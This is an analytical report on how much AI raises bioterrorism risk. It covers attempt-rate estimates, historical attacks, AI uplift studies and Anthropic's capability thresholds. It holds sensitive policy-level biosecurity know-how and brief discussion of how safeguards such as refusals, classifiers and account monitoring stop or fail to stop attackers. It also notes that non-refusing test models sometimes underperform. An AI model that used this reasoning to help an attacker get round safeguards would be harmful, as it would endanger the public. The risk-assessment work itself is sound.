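$$N^* = \frac{\ln(n_{\text{weak}}/n_{\text{strong}})}{\ln(p_{\text{strong}}/p_{\text{weak}})} = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 3} \approx 6.3.$$

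With more steps than that, the few capable actors pose the greater risk. If they are also ten times as likely to try as the weak actors, the threshold falls to about 4.2 steps.

Sandberg and Nelson use a continuous range of actors instead of two groups and reach a similar result. When an attack takes many steps, the perpetrator is likely to be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors become the more likely perpetrators. AI could have a similar effect by making each step easier. In the example, raising the weak actors' chance of completing each step from 0.3 to 0.6 in an eight-step attack increases their successes from 66 to about 17,000.

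Montague (2023) attributes nearly the opposite conclusion to Sandberg and Nelson, that weak actors together make up most of the danger. In their model, that is true only when the chain is short. Montague also notes their caveat that one step much harder than the others could change who is most dangerous. In a three-step attack with the numbers above, the weak actors would succeed 27,000 times and the strong 729 times. If the last step is so hard that only one in 10,000 weak actors passes it, compared with half of the strong ones, the weak actors succeed nine times and the strong 405 times. Using an average difficulty for all the steps would hide this change.

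### What terrorists have actually tried

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had far more money than most terrorists. Righetti cites estimates that it was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. That spending would be roughly twice what South Africa's government is thought to have spent on its biological weapons programme. The cult still failed several times to produce usable biological agents before it gave up and made a chemical weapon. Righetti suggests that it could not keep its equipment sterile, and its attempts to spread what it had made also failed.

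Aum's trouble was partly organisational. Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, on why Aum and four state programmes achieved so little. She argues that such programmes depend on unwritten practical knowledge that people pass on by working together. Secrecy hinders this and forces managers to trust results they cannot check. The blogger found her explanation persuasive but had not checked the history.

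A lone actor avoids some of these problems because he has no managers or recruits, but he also has nobody to supply the skills he lacks.

The anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from someone who already had the skills to prepare them. The main suspect was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who researched anthrax. His suspected motive was to win political support for his vaccine programme, not to cause a global catastrophe. Anthrax also doesn't normally spread between people, so the letters could harm only people exposed to their contents.

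*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project in which life scientists discussed the danger that research could be misused. Most thought this risk was very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. Participants pointed out that the anthrax letters were the only large case to come out of research. Only one participant reported involvement in a case of suspected deliberate misuse.

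Righetti uses a database that records 581 attempts by groups and individuals outside government to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 48 involved an individual pursuing a biological agent, and most of those concerned toxins, which are poisonous but do not spread. Righetti counts 13 cases involving other biological agents between 1993 and 2024. No terrorist has successfully used a disease that spreads from person to person, and both al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards non-contagious weapons.

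### Turning the record into a rate

When an event has never happened, forecasters often look for a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to suggest how often the new one will occur. Righetti tries several. He counts someone as trying if they put in at least a month of serious effort to make a virus for use as a weapon. This excludes people who only fantasise about it, but includes many who would soon give up. He assumes that about a third of those who spend one month would last three months, and only 8% would last a year.

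| Reference class | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases | about 0.01 | roughly right, because its errors may cancel |
| Plots to assassinate an American president | about 0.1 in his main text, 0.0025 in his appendix | close to a best guess |
| Public mass shootings in the United States | about 0.015 | more than ten times too high |
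| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | about 0.3 | more than ten times too high |
| Extreme beliefs, multiplied by how often believers turn violent | about 0.0005 | probably too low |
| Survey answers about biology PhDs | 1 to 100 | too high |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | too high |

The first figure comes from the 13 biological cases. About half of the people whose education was known had a degree, so Righetti counts six or seven attempts over 30 years among about 21 million graduates, or roughly one attempt per 100 million graduates per year. He thinks the figure could be too low because databases miss plots that never got far. It could also be too high, because someone who pursued a weapon that does not spread may not have wanted to start an epidemic.

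Righetti also uses a second set of cases, compiled by Rose Hadshar to identify organisations that would have pursued an epidemic if the science had allowed it. It contains one strong candidate, Aum, and six possible ones between 1970 and 2024. Counting these as about two and a half cases gives a rate of roughly 0.002 per million. The cases are better evidence about organised groups than about lone actors, since Righetti's definition of a lone actor excludes Aum.

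Righetti also compares epidemic terrorism with other kinds of violence, on which there is more data. Epidemic terrorism seems to him rarer than plots to assassinate a president, but he thinks many attempts go unrecorded, so he treats the two as about equally common. He gives two very different rates for the same 32 assassination plots. In the main text he divides them by 400 million person-years, which gives about 0.1 per million person-years. In the appendix he gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix appears to be right, because an average of 175 million American adults over almost 80 years comes to about 14 billion person-years, or roughly 400 million per plot.

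This matters because Righetti's final rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is about midway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. With the lower assassination figure, the midpoint would be 0.005. The appendix's final estimate is 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the rate in the main text. Taken literally, 0.03 would make a science graduate twice as likely to spend a month on an epidemic weapon as an American adult is to commit a public mass shooting, but Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than public mass shootings.

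Estimating attempts from people's beliefs gets around the shortage of past cases, but the data are even weaker. Righetti used the size of online communities, among other things, to estimate that about 450,000 Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views that could justify causing an epidemic. He then used how often people with other extreme beliefs act on them to estimate that an American would make an attempt once every ten years, with a 90% interval from more than once a year to once every 180 years. He considers this too low because it covers only three kinds of ideology and leaves out people who want to kill but have no ideology. But many members of online communities are joking, so counting them could make the estimate too high.

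*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The specialists' typical estimate was that about one in 100,000 biology PhDs would make an attempt each year. Among 150,000 PhDs, that would mean three attempts every two years. Two respondents' answers implied one in a thousand, or 150 attempts a year. Righetti calls some of the results absurd and suspects that people misread the question.

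For his model he settles on attempt rates of 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. Multiplied by the number of capable people in each group, these give:

| | Capable people | Attempt rate per million per year | Expected attempts per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Science graduates | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Everyone else | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

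These add up to about one attempt per century by someone able to succeed, without further help from AI. Righetti gives a yearly chance of 1%, with a 90% interval of 0.1% to 8%. Lowering the graduates' rate to 0.005 would reduce the total by only about a quarter, because biologists account for two thirds of it. The biologists' rate is the most important number in the table, but it has the least evidence behind it. Righetti set it at ten times the rate for other graduates because experts probably think of the idea more readily and expect to succeed, and the survey suggested the same.

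### Is the intent really that rare?

Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination gets it with much less work than starting an epidemic. An epidemic could also kill their families, their supporters and the people they claim to fight for. Terrorists tend to prefer methods that have worked before. Even al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its "scale and complexity". A 2013 study by Ackerman and Pinson, cited by Righetti, found that lone actors usually choose simpler plots. COVID-19 showed how much damage an epidemic can do, but it does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

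These are good reasons to think the typical terrorist won't try, but they are weaker evidence about the exceptions, and one exception could be enough. A lone actor has fewer allies to protect and no organisation to talk him out of it. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, found people online who said they would welcome a disease that reduced the human population. Someone who wants notoriety may prefer an attack nobody has carried out before. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed considered an attempt plausible as a "once-in-a-generation" event, which is compatible with extremely few people having the intent.

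The public record may also leave out most attempts. In the US, it includes about eight incidents involving one plant toxin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the toxin, about 30 times as many. If plots to start an epidemic are equally underreported, a rate of 0.001 per million based on public cases becomes 0.03, enough to close the gap between Righetti's appendix and his main text. But nobody has shown that the same multiplier applies, and people who would use the plant toxin are a different and probably much larger group than those who would try to start an epidemic.

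The rate of attacks can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and people with no direct link to a group carried out about half of them. Some studies suggest that media coverage of suicides and public shootings encourages imitators. One heavily publicized attempt to start an epidemic could therefore lead to several more, which an average over the previous 50 years would not predict.

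The most serious objection to relying on the record is that people may have avoided biological weapons because they expected to fail. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attacks have been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience and also found that the work is hard. Her conclusion is more reassuring, because she thinks near-term AI may not make the work much easier. The two sources differ more on how long the work will stay hard than on why attacks have been rare.

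We can partly test how many people would try by looking at those who already have the skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare. If many people wanted to cause an epidemic and lacked only the ability, we would expect some of these graduates to have tried.

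But the group with all the necessary skills is too small for this to prove much. Suppose that there were 22,000 capable biologists throughout the past 25 years, that none of them tried, and that the police would have noticed if they had. That makes 550,000 person-years without an attempt. If the true rate were 5.5 attempts per million person-years, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%, so rates that high or higher are unlikely. At Righetti's estimate of 0.3 per million, the chance would be about 85%. The absence of attempts is therefore evidence against the highest answers in the survey, but it barely helps distinguish Righetti's figure from zero.

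### Skill and intent affect each other

Multiplying the number of capable people by the average attempt rate gives the right answer only if capable people are as likely to try as everyone else. Suppose a population of one million includes 10,000 capable people and makes an average of 0.1 attempts per year. With those numbers fixed, the expected rate of capable attempts is one every thousand years if skill and intent are unrelated, one every ten years if everyone who tries is capable, and zero if no capable person ever tries.

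There are reasons to expect that people who are more able to carry out such an attack are also more likely to try. Specialists are more aware that it is possible, and the suspect in the anthrax case was one of them. The decision to try also depends on the expected chance of success. Righetti compares a person who would need a year for a 1% chance of success with one who would need only three months for a 20% chance, and who therefore has far more reason to begin.

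People with technical training could also be less likely to attempt an attack. Several reviewers of Righetti's estimates thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become extremists, because they tend to be better off and less drawn to religious extremism, though two reviewers argued the opposite. Years of training also give colleagues time to notice that something is wrong.

AI makes this harder to estimate because it could change both numbers. Becoming capable with a model's help doesn't give a novice a virologist's motives, so applying the specialists' attempt rate to every newly capable person could greatly overstate the danger. But if the work looks easier, some people who had dismissed the idea may reconsider. In the scenario where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, Righetti leaves the biologists' rate unchanged and doubles the rate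 for the other two groups. The doubling is a guess, and some of his reviewers who also considered raising the rates decided that doing so was too speculative.

If AI increases the number of capable graduates tenfold and also doubles how often they try, the number of capable attempts rises twentyfold. A study that measures only whether novices can do the laboratory work would miss the doubling, and a survey of extremists' intentions would miss the tenfold increase.

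### Who could narrow the estimate

The most useful evidence would be a count of plots the public never heard about, with enough detail to tell whether the people involved wanted an epidemic, how long they worked and why they stopped. Police forces and intelligence agencies are most likely to have this evidence, but even they may have only part of it, because American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent.

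The US Department of Homeland Security has assessed the risk of bioterrorism several times. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the method the department used in 2006 and found that it covered only two of the five steps the committee considered necessary. Such an assessment could still draw on secret evidence about intent that academics cannot see.

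Companies have some of the evidence too. Firms that sell synthetic DNA know about suspicious orders, though some report them to the police and others only refuse them. AI developers can see what people ask their models. A request for dangerous information is much weaker evidence than a month of work, because students, journalists and safety testers ask for it too. But a developer could look for users who come back for weeks with the practical questions that arise once someone has started the work.

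These organisations rarely have complete information. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026) describes a June 2025 roundtable at which experts from government, industry and universities discussed obstacles to identifying threats that combine AI and biology, particularly deliberate misuse. Righetti doubts that further research will do much to reduce the uncertainty about intent, though he thinks government agencies with private information have a better chance.

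A good count could at least distinguish between his two rates. Among 20 million graduates worldwide, 0.001 attempts per million per year means one attempt every 50 years, and 0.03 means six per decade. About a quarter of these graduates live in the United States, so at the higher rate even a perfect American record would contain only one or two attempts per decade on average, with a 22% chance of none. If every country pooled a perfect record of the past ten years, the chance of finding none at that rate would fall to about one in 400.

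## Measuring what AI adds to an attacker's ability

Besides the number of people who would try, an estimate must include how likely each of them is to succeed and how much AI raises that chance. Researchers have measured this uplift most thoroughly in biology. They first tested models' knowledge, then had experts grade attack plans that people wrote with a model's help, and more recently tested what beginners could do in a laboratory.

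Uplift can sound large or small depending on how a study reports it. Suppose 50% of people succeed at a task without a model and 80% succeed with one. The success rate is 1.6 times as high with the model. But the odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, rise from 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 4. Both figures are correct, but only the first can be used to multiply probabilities along an attack chain.

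### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about practical problems that virologists face at work. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Experts scored 22% on average, with 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could look up anything but could not ask a colleague or a language model.

Models do much better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), its report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1.

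Small differences between scores mean little. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on Anthropic's old version of the test, but lost by 55% to 59% on the recently updated one.

A high benchmark score shows that a model can answer a specialist's well-posed question. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave questions from eight biology benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

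With models, the participants' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5% without models and 28% with them, which is higher than the experts' score.

The models often did better alone than beginners did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and beginners using them scored 25%, so many participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. Participants with models were also overconfident, and were right about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

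The models made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, where participants scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Everyone in that part of the study had received the published paper describing the method they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models with little to add. This explanation is uncertain, because participants were also missing part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. If it is right, much of the uplift on the other benchmarks came from finding the right information, and someone who already had that information would gain much less.

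### Plans graded by experts

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first studies of attack planning. In 2023, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to research how somebody might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the students would have found with a search engine.

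The research organisation RAND added the missing comparison in 2024. It divided 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models into teams, and randomly assigned each team either the internet alone or the internet and a model. Each team wrote a plan for a biological attack, and the plans from teams with a model did not score significantly higher than the others. OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4 and 100 people, half of whom had doctorates in biology, and also found no statistically significant benefit from using the model.

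Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's later trials, by contrast, showed notable uplift, which was one reason Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, describes one of these trials. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

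Graders can judge a plan only on paper, and a better grade doesn't always mean a better chance of success. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which graders counted critical failures in experts' plans. The plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. None of the experts produced a complete protocol. If each critical failure is enough to ruin an attempt, a plan with four will fail as surely as one with seven. The improvement would matter only if it continued, or if the person following the plan could spot and fix the remaining errors.

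The same summary gives an average of 5.6 failures for Claude Opus 4.5, so people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the model before it. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful for this task, or the difference of one failure between small groups could be chance.

### Trials in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Both groups had about three days to complete a common but complex procedure that was safe for beginners.

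On the first attempt, one of the five people without the model succeeded, compared with three of the five who had it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the reported totals were three without the model and four with it. The total of three is puzzling, because the text mentions only one additional success in that group, which would make two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a test of the method and say its results are consistent with uplift.

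They also recommend tasks that few or none of the comparison group can finish, because a model can add little if most people can complete the task without it. But a task can also be so hard that almost nobody finishes it even with a model.

The largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. That is 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work, which is the least effort that Righetti counts as an attempt.

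Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

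Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose the share of people who completed all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about two and a half.

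People with models did better on other measures. A larger share of them succeeded on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was on a task that 69% of people with models completed, compared with 55% of those without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, but without helping many more of them finish in time.

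After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a language model would multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% *credible interval* of 0.74 to 2.62. This means there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but under the same assumptions there is an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

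The statistical model that gives a ratio of 1.42 for a single task directly estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 1.42 by itself for each task in an attack, which would give 2.9 for three tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that a careful person who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI help.

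The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had free use of a stocked laboratory and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't study the tasks at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, people with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

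The models available to Hong's participants included Claude Opus 4, whose results in Anthropic's plan-writing trials had helped persuade the company to strengthen its protections. Yet these participants were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people with only the internet. This suggests that a better plan may add little when a beginner has to carry it out. It doesn't prove that the graders in Anthropic's trials were wrong, because the tasks and the people were different and many of Hong's participants relied on other models.

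### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

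| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most people expected too much of both the beginners and the models. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is at first. But their median forecasts imply the smallest proportional benefit from models, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated from the pooled data. This may be luck, since the survey included only 17 virologists.

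Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median answer was 0.3% before they knew the results. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results and one another's forecasts, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

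This is a modest change for a result that surprised most of the forecasters, but it is reasonable, because the question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and a trial of 2025 models is only indirect evidence about 2028. The forecasters thought that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of beginners succeeded with models and 5% without. In that case their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk. Much of the risk they were estimating has nothing to do with beginners, which is why a ratio from a laboratory trial can't simply be applied to the total. For the same reason, their answers don't directly test Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that the risk grows in proportion to the number of capable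 people.

### How Anthropic decides that a model is dangerous

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new ones. CB-1 resembles OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, and CB-2 resembles part of its "Critical" threshold.

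Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, which it had assessed three weeks earlier, and no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model passes CB-1, and describes its classification of earlier models as conservative. The automated evidence includes the Virology Capabilities Test and two long planning tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the planning tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. These scores are a good reason for caution, but they don't measure how many more people with science degrees could make a weapon. Anthropic plans to retire another of its tests because it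 increasingly doubts that a good score means the resulting design would work.

The CB-2 decision relies more on human judgement. Anthropic had experts try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rate its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model provides nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it provides rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

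Such scores come from very few people. The chemistry result depends on three experts. On one task, two of them found the model about as good as a specialist, while the third thought it was useless. They may have asked for different things, or some may have been better at getting answers from the model. Replacing one expert could change the overall impression.

Anthropic also commissioned a defensive exercise with five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

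This is the most worrying result in the assessment, since CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce specialists. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion or rating said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no comparison group working without a model to confirm this. It also ended with a written plan, so it has the same limits as other studies that grade plans.

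Anthropic reports, however, that Mythos 5.1 produces few new ideas, judges strategy badly and makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten. Until someone challenged it, the model also tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were not a problem. People with relevant expertise were more likely to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

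A model below the CB-2 threshold can still help experts considerably. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated CB-2 threshold among recent changes to the company's policy, so anyone comparing decisions from different years needs to check that the definition was the same.

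Anthropic sets the thresholds, does most of the testing and decides what the results mean. It has a commercial interest in finding that its models are safe to sell, though it has so far been willing to treat them as CB-1 on uncertain evidence. It also uses outside testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design, which had also run the crop exercise, and METR among those that tested the model before its release.

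### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

*Tacit knowledge* is unwritten practical skill, such as knowing how a healthy sample looks or how firmly to handle a tool. If Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that weapons programmes depend on it, a chatbot trained on every textbook might still teach poorly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still describes non-experts' limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers.

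Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering this barrier, and cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work when describing it. But their participants did everything on a computer, so the study supports the part of the claim about specialist knowledge and provides almost no evidence about manual skill. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on laboratory work an urgent open question.

Hong's trial offers better evidence, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. Hong and colleagues had expected one of the core tasks to be difficult because people usually learn it directly from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Videos may convey some of what weapons scholars call tacit knowledge, which would help explain why YouTube was so popular with participants. On a harder task, the models often gave participants wrong technical details. Better models could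 fix those errors, because the details were ordinary written knowledge rather than hands-on skill.

The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore strongest for complete projects. A state programme or a terrorist group has to get many procedures to work together, and to find out why they fail when nobody nearby has done them. Hong's participants worked on separate tasks with prepared materials, so the trial shows that determined beginners can pick up some individual skills in a few weeks, but not that they could run a project from beginning to end.

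In 2024, Peppin and colleagues raised a related objection to the whole field. They called the evidence nascent, often speculative and limited by immature methods, and noted that most of the studies they reviewed had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte bought that year. They wanted researchers to study the entire attack chain, because getting information is only an early step. Their criticism of the methods is less true now that Hong's trial exists, but there is still no trial of the entire chain, nor should there be, since it would mean carrying out an attack.

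### Common errors

Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the models of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the studies they reviewed found no *statistically significant* uplift, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people finished, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

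Researchers need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10% at the usual standard of significance. That is more than five times the size of Hong's groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues respond by giving up on statistical significance and recommending that researchers record in detail where people get stuck and how the model helps them. Such records would explain how uplift works, but a government that has to decide how much the risk has grown would still need a number. Measuring progress through many small stages, as Hong and colleagues did, is a useful compromise, provided that getting further makes success more likely.

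Refusals can hide what a model can do. When Zhang and colleagues scored models working alone on one of their benchmarks, they counted each refusal as a zero, so a model that refused could get the same score as one that couldn't do the task. Anthropic avoids most of this problem by testing versions of its models trained not to refuse, though it reports that even these occasionally refuse or underperform. Results from these versions show what a model could do for someone who defeats its safeguards, but overstate the help an ordinary customer would get.

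Laboratory trials also go out of date quickly. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. This is fair, but it doesn't justify assuming that newer models give beginners enough help to succeed in the laboratory. Models were already beating most experts on virology questions when Hong's beginners struggled there, so higher scores on the same questions are weak evidence that a beginner would now succeed.

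Finally, a study of beginners may miss the people who gain the most. Somebody with laboratory training can ask better questions and notice bad answers, and according to the review from September, experts can use AI to fill gaps in neighbouring fields. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, access to the model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by about 0.9 points out of ten and students' by about 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. The concern about experts is not only theoretical, since Anthropic has blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This description doesn't establish whether the scientists intended any harm.

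Righetti's figures allow a rough estimate of how many capable attempts each group could add. If AI made all 150,000 biologists with doctorates able to carry out an attack, and their attempt rate stayed the same, they would make 4.5 capable attempts per century instead of 0.66. If AI made one in ten of the 20 million science graduates able to do so, graduates would make six instead of 0.3. Trained biologists need less help and would probably become capable sooner, but a model that gave even a small share of graduates this ability could eventually add more attempts. Hong's trial is evidence only about people close to the second group, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the first.

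## Subtracting safeguards and defences

Hong's trial and many of Anthropic's tests used models without their usual safeguards, so they measure how much help an attacker could get if nobody tried to stop them. A case built on such results overstates the risk unless it accounts for safeguards and defences.

Some of these layers remove only what AI adds. If a developer blocks an attacker, he still has the internet and succeeds as often as he would have before the model existed. Checks on materials, policing and public health work against every attacker, including one who has never used a chatbot. Let $p_0$ be the chance of success with other tools and $p_1$ the chance with the model's full help. If a share $b$ of attackers get that help despite the safeguards, and a share $d$ of otherwise successful attacks get past the remaining defences, the added risk per attempt is

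$$b \times d \times (p_1 - p_0).$$

Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. Safeguards that keep nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help would lower the average chance to 1.4%. Without those safeguards, a check on materials that stops nine in ten attackers would lower it to 0.5%, which is less than the 1% chance before the model existed.

### Five layers

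Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers that block what the training misses, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. Outside testers look for weaknesses. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute works with developers to find and fix them before many people use a model.

The share of dangerous requests a safeguard catches is a poor guide to how often it stops an attacker, because that also depends on how many requests he needs to make. Suppose monitoring catches only 5% of dangerous requests, but a single detection ends the attacker's access for good. If he needs 100 answers, he has a 0.6% chance of getting them all, compared with 95% if he needs only one.

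A company can also reserve its strongest models for customers it has checked. This keeps out anonymous novices, but a credential check would let through many of the biologists with doctorates who account for most of the capable attempts in Righetti's estimates. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, probably would have qualified too.

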